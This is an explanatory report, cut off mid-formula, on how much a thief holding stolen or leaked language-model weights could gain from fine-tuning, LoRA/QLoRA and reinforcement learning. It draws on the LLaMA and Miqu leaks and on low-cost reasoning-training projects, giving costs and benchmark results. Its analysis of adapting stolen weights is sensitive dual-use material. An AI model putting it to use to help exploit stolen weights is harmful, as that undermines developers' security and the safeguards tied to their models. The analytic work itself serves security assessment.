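# Adapting stolen model weights through fine-tuning and low-cost post-training

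## Model weights, post-training and the thief's starting point

The weights of a large language model are the numbers it learned in training. RAND, a US research institute, says they encode the model's core capabilities. The weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and operations that process text, together determine how the model responds to any input. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the running system. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish theirs for download. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

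Someone who steals private weights can run the model without its developer and train it further, for instance on a specialist field or a private body of code. The original model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but what a small team with modest money and hardware can add to it depends heavily on what the team has besides the weights.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have over a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Post-training is all the training that follows, and a finished model is one that has had a great deal of it to prepare it for release.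 A thief who takes the version that customers use gets a finished model, whereas many published experiments start from a base model.

### What a weight file holds and what it lacks

Model weights are stored as a long list of tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Contributors to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* point out that the file also shows each tensor's size and usually a descriptive name, and that some formats include architectural details. One contributor guessed that rebuilding a working model from named tensors alone could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the architecture was new. The same contributor recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.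 Others replied that a thief who can reach the weights can very likely reach part of the code too. These are guesses by forum users, but the reply is persuasive because a company has to keep the software that runs a model close to the weights to serve customers.

Software that runs a model is not software that trains one. Even developers who publish weights usually hold back the training code and datasets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts. Meta's Llama releases, for example, include code for running the models and none for training them. The thief therefore starts in roughly the position of anyone who downloads an open-weight model, probably with worse documentation. Several things are missing:

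- The training data does not come with the weights. A model can recite fragments of what it read, but nobody can extract the original collection from it in usable form.
- The training code is absent, along with the settings that the developer found by trial and error.
- Reinforcement learning needs environments, meaning tasks together with the software in which the model attempts them. A coding environment might hold a repository, a bug report and a working test system.
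- It also needs verifiers, the programs or models that score each attempt.
- The staff who know why the last run failed stay with their employer.

Practitioners consider staff very important to post-training. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and Timbers look back on their work at Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models in full. Lambert recalls that post-training the Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to the limits of what Ai2 could organise, and that the recipe stayed simple partly for that reason. When companies and nonprofits ask for advice on their recipes, Lambert tells them that useful advice would require about twenty hours a week of working through the details.

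Post-training recipes have also become more elaborate. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, went through a single three-step pipeline. Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3 in 2024. For DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then merged their skills into one.

All this concerns building a general model that competes at the frontier. A thief who wants one extra skill has less to do. Interconnects describes specialist models as cheap to make, since training on a single domain is well understood. The hard part is mostly combining many skills in one model without improving some at the expense of others. Much of that work has already been done in a stolen finished model, and the thief benefits from it as long as the new training does not undo it.

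### Training on examples and on text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of post-training. The trainer collects requests paired with good answers, and the training program adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of the good answer a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer. Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad mix of requests and good replies, and it is the step that turns a base model into something like an assistant. For InstructGPT, people wrote the examples. Today another model often writes them, which makes the procedure a case of distillation: training one model on the outputs of another. Good examples are then cheap, provided that a better model exists to produce them. A thief who already holds one of the best models has fewer teachers to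 turn to.

Continued pretraining uses the original objective, next-token prediction, on a large body of text from one domain, such as source code or legal judgments. The text contains no requests or model answers. This method suits cases where the model lacks knowledge, while a few thousand SFT examples mostly change how the model uses the knowledge it has. Continued pretraining also needs far more text and computing than a small SFT run, and the model needs some instruction tuning afterward if it has lost its habits as an assistant.

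Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that SFT can teach new patterns of reasoning but tends to lower performance on problems unlike the training examples. Reinforcement learning afterwards repairs some of the loss, unless the model has badly overfitted its examples. This is one reason SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning.

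### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts at a task. An automatic check scores each attempt, such as by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running a program's tests, so nobody needs to write worked solutions. Ai2 coined the name in its Tülu 3 paper of November 2024, and two months later DeepSeek made the method central to its R1 reasoning model.

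One complete attempt is a rollout. The trainer needs a rule that turns scores into changes in the weights, and the most common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model produces a group of G rollouts for the same task. Each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G.

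Training then makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs. Thinking Machines used only the subtraction in its experiments.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each of the six wrong ones has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages sum to zero, and each correct attempt has three times the weight of a wrong one.

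Now suppose all eight attempts fail. The average is 0, so every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, the weights do not change, and the compute used for the attempts is wasted. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0.

So the model must already succeed sometimes. If it solves a task with probability p on each independent rollout, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. That is about 90% at p = 25%, 7.7% at p = 1% and 0.8% at p = 0.1%. Larger groups help somewhat. At p = 1%, a group of 32 contains both about 27% of the time, but it takes four times as many rollouts. Thinking Machines sampled 32 rollouts per problem in one experiment. DeepSeek reports using 16 per question for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without any SFT, with 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in all.

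A trainer has several options when the model never solves a task. Training on easier tasks of the same kind may raise its success rate on the hard ones, a verifier can give partial credit, and SFT on worked solutions can help it reach its first successes. All three methods need material that does not come with the weights.

Researchers dispute whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Hu and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which the trained models clearly won at k = 1 but the base models caught up at large k, which suggests that training had concentrated the models on good answers they could already reach. Other researchers have found solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not produce. The survey reconciles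 these results by proposing that reinforcement learning extends a model's range when earlier training has supplied the component skills, and otherwise mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. This is a good hypothesis rather than a law, since its support comes largely from controlled synthetic tasks. It fits a related finding that base models that already check their work and backtrack gain from reinforcement learning, while models without these habits struggle to benefit from identical training.

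A strong stolen model can learn from tasks that a weak one never solves, because it will sometimes succeed at them. But it will also solve most ordinary exercises every time, and it learns nothing from those. Public problem sets that worked well for a small open model may therefore be useless, and the thief must find or build tasks that the model sometimes fails, with verifiers that can judge its answers.

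### LoRA adapters and mixture-of-experts models

The methods above say how to change the weights but not how many of them to change. Full-parameter training updates every one, and it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model. The main cheaper alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

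W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The trainer picks a small value for r, which is called the rank. In practice, a constant multiplies BA to scale the change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

A 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, a size found in DeepSeek's large models, has about 51.4 million weights. At rank 16, B and A each have 7,168 × 16 = 114,688 entries, so there are 229,376 numbers to train, about 0.45% of the number in the original matrix. The full set of these additions across the model is a LoRA adapter, a small file that works only with the original weights.

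Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full-parameter training on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. The two methods performed the same in SFT on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA learned less efficiently when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, which makes it a poor fit for large-scale continued pretraining. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, LoRA matched full-parameter training even at rank 1.

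The proposed explanation is that a right-or-wrong score provides little information. Each rollout yields at most one bit, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts each yields at most 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. SFT provides information with every token of every example, so it can use up an adapter's capacity much sooner.

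Other studies have broadly similar results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full-parameter training in reinforcement learning from human preferences. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models through their own written reflections, reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full-parameter accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, with 1.3% of the trainable parameters. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that full-parameter training is better.

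There are reasons for caution. The reinforcement learning runs at Thinking Machines used models of about 8 billion weights and covered only mathematics. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that researchers understand LoRA less well under RLVR than under SFT. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different internal structure, even when the models score equally.

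Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through every weight. An MoE model splits much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, with eight experts active in each MoE layer. Each token therefore needs no more computation than in a much smaller model, but all the experts must stay loaded because the next token may need different ones. Someone with a stolen MoE model thus needs enough memory for the whole model. LoRA still works on such models. In a test that covered only SFT, Thinking Machines gave every expert in the Qwen model its own adapter and divided the rank by eight, which kept the adapters in the same proportion to the experts as elsewhere in the network.

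### Why the evidence comes from public cases

The most direct evidence would be a documented theft followed by a documented attempt at further training, but no such case is public. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised a Financial Times investigation that treats the theft of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights as a danger, but mentioned no actual theft. As of 5 December 2026, then, there is no publicly known theft of the complete weights of a leading laboratory's flagship model. One may still have happened, since a victim may not notice or disclose it, and a thief has every reason to hide it.

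Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers some of the original model's behaviour without the weights leaving the developer's servers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI about distillation by Chinese companies, which allegedly collected the outputs of American models and trained their own on them. Reports that describe this as "extracting" models can give the impression that the companies took the weights.

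The public record does contain many cases of outsiders training models they did not build. A few worked with leaked weights, and most with weights the developer had published. Their technical position resembles a thief's in the respects that matter most here. They had the weights but lacked the original data and usually the training code, and they had to supply their own tasks, verifiers and staff. Many also reported what they spent and how the model scored before and after training, which a thief is unlikely to do.

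## LLaMA and Miqu: leaked models that outsiders fine-tuned

In two well-documented cases, a language model's weights leaked to the public and outsiders trained the model further. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. Both leaks included the complete model, unlike the 2026 theft of partial weights from the hosting company Fireworks AI. The two models are long out of date, but comparing them is still useful because LLaMA was a base model, while Mistral had already trained Miqu to follow instructions.

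### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Only researchers could get access, and Meta approved them case by case, CyberScoop reported. About a week after the announcement, on 3 March, someone posted a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer downloading, on the web forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link led to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page for the company to add the torrent link there.

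Hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on very cheap hardware. The programmer Simon Willison recorded their progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March one person ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. By 14 March it ran on an old phone at one second per token. Some of these people may have had Meta's approval to use the model, so the record is only a rough guide to how far the leaked copies had spread.

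A group at Stanford released its own version of LLaMA on 13 March. In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started from 175 human-written requests and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write similar ones until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model then took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100. Meta had used about 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model.

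Five of the student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 in a blind test, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. They were grading their own model on single questions, and they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For instance, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974.

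Vicuna followed on 30 March, from a team at several universities. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports training on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to ShareGPT, so the data cost nothing. Computing cost about $140 for the 7-billion-weight model and $300 for the 13-billion one, using discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. GPT-4 gave each model's answers to 80 questions marks out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, which is the basis of the team's claim of "90% ChatGPT quality". The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. Vicuna also performed poorly at mathematics and reasoning.

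Alpaca and Vicuna would very likely have existed without the leak, so neither is really evidence of what a leak makes possible. Both teams were academic and placed their models under Meta's non-commercial licence, and the Stanford group asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. The leak mattered for people Meta had not approved, who could now use Stanford's published data and training recipe to repeat the work for about $100.

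### QLoRA and the memory problem

Alpaca and Vicuna each needed eight data-centre GPUs, and both used LLaMA's smaller versions. Full-parameter training of the 65-billion-weight version takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory, according to Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*. That works out at 12 bytes per weight. The weight itself takes 2 bytes, its gradient (the direction in which training should move it) takes 2, and the usual optimiser keeps two running averages that take 8 between them:

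65 billion × (2 + 2 + 8) bytes = 780 GB.

LoRA removes most of this, because only the small adapter needs gradients and running averages. The frozen weights still take up 65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB of memory. QLoRA compresses them to 4 bits each, or 32.5 GB in total.

The compression, called quantization, works on blocks of 64 weights. A program divides each block by its largest absolute value, then rounds every result to the nearest of 16 permitted values. These values lie closer together near zero, where most of the weights in a trained network fall. The program must also store each block's scale. At 32 bits per block, the scales would add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, or about 4 GB in all, so QLoRA compresses the scales too and gets this down to 0.127 bits, or about 1 GB. During training, the program expands each matrix back to 16 bits just before using it. With W₄ for the compressed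 matrix, the layer computes with

W′ = expand(W₄) + BA,

where B and A, the adapter's two matrices, stay in 16 bits throughout.

The whole run then fits on one 48 GB GPU. In a separate test on very short texts, *ModuLoRA* (2023) reports 36.7 GB for QLoRA on the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, against 360.4 GB for LoRA on uncompressed weights. Compressing the weights to 4 bits hardly affected accuracy. When Dettmers and colleagues tuned all four LLaMA sizes on two datasets, the 4-bit models averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the 16-bit models averaged 53.0%. *AQLoRA* (2026) still uses QLoRA as the standard of comparison, and some teams now train adapters on 4-bit versions of models with a trillion weights.

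The same group used QLoRA to train a family of chat models called Guanaco on about 9,000 example conversations. Training the 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer GPU, and the largest took 24 hours on one professional GPU. The researchers also released 32 adapters trained on eight datasets. In practice, people with leaked copies of LLaMA could use the adapters as easily as approved researchers could.

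### Did the tuned models know more?

Guanaco 65B scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total on Vicuna's 80 questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The uncertainty was about 4 points either way, and the score depended on whose answer GPT-4 read first. The fine-tuning that produced Guanaco made LLaMA 65B a far better chatbot, but its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.2%.

FLAN v2, a large collection of academic language tasks, had the opposite effect, producing the best MMLU scores of the eight datasets but the worst chatbots. Its 65-billion-weight model scored only 48.4% of ChatGPT's total. Its benefit on MMLU also shrank as the models grew, from 9.4 points at 7 billion weights to 4.5 at 13 billion, 1.4 at 33 billion and 0.5 at 65 billion. The larger models could apparently already do most of what the examples taught.

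In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the gap between chat quality and ability. They trained GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's and rated roughly 70% as equal or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Adding more ChatGPT data did not help.

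The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned version did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question did so 83% of the time. Fine-tuning also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers who did not know a subject had little besides these signals to judge answers by. The paper includes a fluent, well-organised answer about reinforcement learning that is completely wrong.

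The study got a different result on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20. Training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 15, while training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, raised it to 27. ChatGPT itself scored 31. The study presents this as evidence that copying one narrow skill is much easier than copying a whole model. But 6,000 pairs can hardly have contained most of the facts needed for the test. The test also counts only exact matches, so a chatty answer loses marks even when it is right. Much of both the fall and the rise therefore probably came from the form of the answers. The model likely already held many of the correct ones, and the short pairs taught it to give them in a form that scored.

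That reading fits the argument in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for tuning. The researchers tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens). Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, the team wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing set of language tasks.

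People compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%. It also beat a 65-billion-weight version of Alpaca that the team had trained on all 52,000 Stanford examples. In smaller experiments, the team found that varied requests and carefully filtered answers helped, while more examples of the same kind did little. Adding 30 dialogues made LIMA much better at long conversations.

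LIMA's results rest mostly on human preferences, which Gudibande and colleagues showed to be an unreliable measure. A win over Alpaca could reflect better style as easily as better access to knowledge. Still, the two papers agree on the main point, that a model gets its abilities from pretraining and light tuning helps it use them. Gudibande and colleagues add that imitation works well for someone who already has a powerful base model and only wants to avoid paying for human-written examples. Their pessimism was about training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, so it does not apply to someone who holds the stronger model's weights.

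### Mistral's Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user posted the link on 4chan the same day. In early tests by enthusiasts, the model matched or outperformed Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, miqu-1-70b trailed only GPT-4.

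Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained the leak in a post that TechBriefly (2024) dates to 31 January. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had released a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. To serve its first customers quickly, Mistral had made that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster. Mensch did not ask for the files to be removed, and suggested only that the uploader "might consider attribution".

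The weights support this account of the model's origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models were trained separately, where values near zero indicate that they were not. The test gave about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for Miqu and Llama 2 70B, close to the smallest number a computer normally stores, and 0.571 for Llama 2 and the separately trained Llama 3.1 70B. Users widely took Miqu for an early version of Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model at the time, but this is less certain because Mensch's post did not name a product.

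The Miqu leak contained only compressed weights. The repository, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, holds three files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, at roughly 2, 4 and 5 bits per weight. A 16-bit copy would take about 138 GB. The accompanying notes, *miqu 70b* on Hugging Face, specify Mistral's instruction format for prompts, so the model had already been trained for chat.

The files were in a format for running models that standard training software could not use. A user named 152334H expanded the 5-bit file to 16 bits and rearranged it for PyTorch, the usual training library. This nearly tripled the file's size without restoring any of the precision lost in Mistral's compression. The converted model's output roughly matched that of the leaked file. An earlier conversion by someone else had got the shapes of some weight matrices wrong.

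The Hugging Face page for the converted copy lists 13 adapters, 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, which combine the weights of several models without any training. One merge, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, interleaves blocks of Miqu's layers with blocks from another Llama 2 derivative to make a model of 120 billion weights. People made these merges even though 152334H had forbidden merging in the licence.

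Few of these versions came with before-and-after scores. Senku is an exception. ShinojiResearch, in *Senku-70B-Full*, describes a QLoRA run on Miqu using SlimOrca, a public set of instruction examples. The batch settings in the training log point to a single GPU. Hugging Face's leaderboard ran the same six tests on both models:

| Test | Miqu, converted | Senku | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science) | 73.04 | 71.50 | −1.54 |
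| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 88.61 | 87.88 | −0.73 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 75.49 | 75.20 | −0.29 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 69.38 | 61.96 | −7.42 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 85.32 | 84.77 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.70 | 71.34 | +3.64 |
| Average | 76.59 | 75.44 | −1.15 |

Only the mathematics score improved, and that gain is doubtful. In 152334H's own run of GSM8K, the mathematics test, the untuned model scored 70.43, nearly three points above the leaderboard's figure. Senku's score on the same test fell from 77.18 to 71.04 when a tester changed only the prompt format. The lower TruthfulQA score is harder to dismiss. ShinojiResearch reports that Senku overtook GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, with a score of 85.09. Miqu was already close to GPT-4 on that test, so the training may have contributed very little.

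Because Miqu's leaked weights were compressed, someone had to expand them before anyone could train on them, and the converted model did not end its answers properly until Senku's new prompt format fixed the fault. QLoRA then compressed the expanded copy to 4 bits again to train Senku. How much ability Miqu lost in the first compression is unknown, because only Mistral could compare it with the original. The permanent loss was probably small, since Dettmers and colleagues found that adapter training on other models recovered the performance lost to 4-bit compression.

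### Why a finished model has less to gain

Miqu is closer than LLaMA to what a theft from a leading company would look like today. Meta had not trained LLaMA for chat, so the people who first fine-tuned it were adding that training themselves, and they could use outputs from ChatGPT, a much better model. Mistral had already trained Miqu for chat, and fine-tuning it on more examples of the same general kind mostly lowered its scores.

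*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this difference by measuring how much information a trainer must add to a model for it to reach a given score. The measure is the length in bits of the program that adapts the model, including any training examples or adapter weights it contains. On mathematics, translation and instruction following, base models could do well, but reaching their best scores typically took megabytes or gigabytes of added information. After the developers' own post-training, the same models reached the same scores with several orders of magnitude less. This before-and-after comparison used only models with 3 and 7 billion weights and tasks that developers routinely train for, so it is weak evidence about unusual specialist work. For ordinary assistant skills, though, an outsider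 can bring out very little more from a model that its developers have already post-trained.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and found that scores on reasoning tasks kept rising, following a power law. They call LIMA's hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises their results as showing that style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continued to benefit from more. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, on a base model of about a billion weights, a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning could then improve the reasoning behind it.

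## From s1 to VibeThinker: reasoning training for under $10,000

Fine-tuning did little for Miqu because Mistral had already given it the skills that its new users tried to add. But in early 2025, many finished models still lacked the valuable skill of working through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had this skill and were far better at mathematics and programming as a result. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models for chat but not for such long reasoning. Several small outside teams added this skill to Qwen models for about $20 to $8,000 in computing.

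Most of them reported scores on the AIME mathematics contest. Each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### s1 and Sky-T1: learning from another model's reasoning

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished chat model with 32 billion weights. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics contests and exams, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer each one. They kept Gemini's reasoning traces, the full working before each answer.

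The team then cut the collection to 1,000 examples. It dropped badly formatted questions and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these it sampled across 50 subject areas, with a preference for long traces. SFT on the result took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a newer data-centre GPU than the A100:

16 × 26/60 ≈ 7 GPU-hours.

Training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% when, as the model was answering questions, the software added the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work. With the same method, the model scored 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, up from 49.0% before training.

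Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer, so the training probably didn't work by teaching correct solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed the model to plenty of reasoning and that the examples activated an ability it already had. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the experiment. A run on all 59,000 examples also supports it, since that run took 394 GPU-hours and solved only one more AIME problem than the small run did without the "Wait" trick. The choice of examples did matter, as training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME. The choice of teacher model also mattered. A later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as the better model.

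NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Sky-T1* in January 2025. The team trained the same Qwen model on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. It checked the answers against known solutions or ran the tests supplied with each programming task, and discarded the wrong ones. It also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the traces in a uniform layout. Before the rewriting, the grading software often searched the wrong part of an answer for the program, and QwQ's measured accuracy on one coding dataset was only about 25%. After the rewriting, it was above 90%.

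Training on the resulting 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours. NovaSky put the cost at about $450, which is $2.96 per GPU-hour. At that price, the final s1 run would have cost about $21. Sky-T1 improved from 16.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 45.5% to 56.8% on GPQA-Diamond. On the medium-difficulty part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it improved from 40.8% to 56.8%.

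NovaSky's first version, trained on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, reached 43.3% on AIME, but adding coding examples lowered the score to 36.7%. The team had to add harder problems of both kinds to recover the loss. Training smaller models gave only modest gains. One with 14 billion weights improved from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench, and the small models often produced repetitive text.

The two teams also report different scores for the Qwen model they both started from. Before either team trained it, the model scored 26.7% on AIME in the s1 tests and 16.7% in NovaSky's, a difference of three problems. A gain measured within one project is therefore more trustworthy than a ranking of models across projects.

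Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was a finished model, yet a few hours of training improved it a great deal. The gain from such training depends more on whether the developer has already trained the skill in question than on whether the model is finished. Leading developers have since made long reasoning a standard part of post-training, so a thief should not expect a current frontier model to improve as much as Qwen2.5 did.

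### TinyZero and DeepScaleR: learning from the model's own attempts

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced on a small scale the method behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. It used Qwen2.5 models and Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 4 can make 25 as 3 × 7 + 4. A few lines of code can generate endless puzzles and check the answers, so the tasks and the verifier cost almost nothing. The published set-up trains a model with 3 billion weights on two GPUs.

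The reported cost was under $30. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described this as a reproduction of DeepSeek's chatbot, but Pan claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The $30 paid for skill at one kind of puzzle, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a general reasoning model.

DeepScaleR, from February 2025, was a more substantial test of reinforcement learning. Luo, Tan and colleagues gathered about 40,000 contest problems and removed those whose answers a program could not check. They started with a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.8% to 43.1%, and its average over five mathematics tests from 48.9% to 57.0%. The run used 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost $4,500, or $1.18 per GPU-hour.

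Luo and colleagues estimated that copying DeepSeek's procedure directly would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, even for a model this small. They avoided most of that by starting with a model that could already reason at length and by limiting rollouts to about 8,000 tokens at first, then raising the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. Short rollouts use less compute, and the model did much of its learning before the longer ones began.

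In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with LoRA adapters on two smaller GPUs. They put the cost of training and testing their best version at $9. That version scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as DeepScaleR.

One side experiment removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the rewards for things like layout, length and avoiding repetition. The resulting model averaged 50.56% over six tests, against 49.45% for the version that was also rewarded for correct answers, although it took 850 training steps to get there instead of 500. Most of the reasoning ability must already have been in the starting model, and the cheap training mainly changed how the model set out its work.

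### VibeThinker-1.5B

In November 2025, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo reported much higher scores from a model of the same size in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained mostly on mathematics. They trained it first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, using mostly public data and some synthetic data of their own.

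This group wanted the SFT stage to produce a model with varied solutions, rather than the usual goal of the highest first-attempt accuracy, on the theory that reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes finds. It saved copies of the model throughout SFT and measured their pass@k on algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. It then averaged the weights of the four copies that scored highest in each subject, one per subject.

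The reinforcement learning method was a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to problems the model solves about half the time. If p is the share of rollouts that succeed, the method multiplies every advantage by

w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5).

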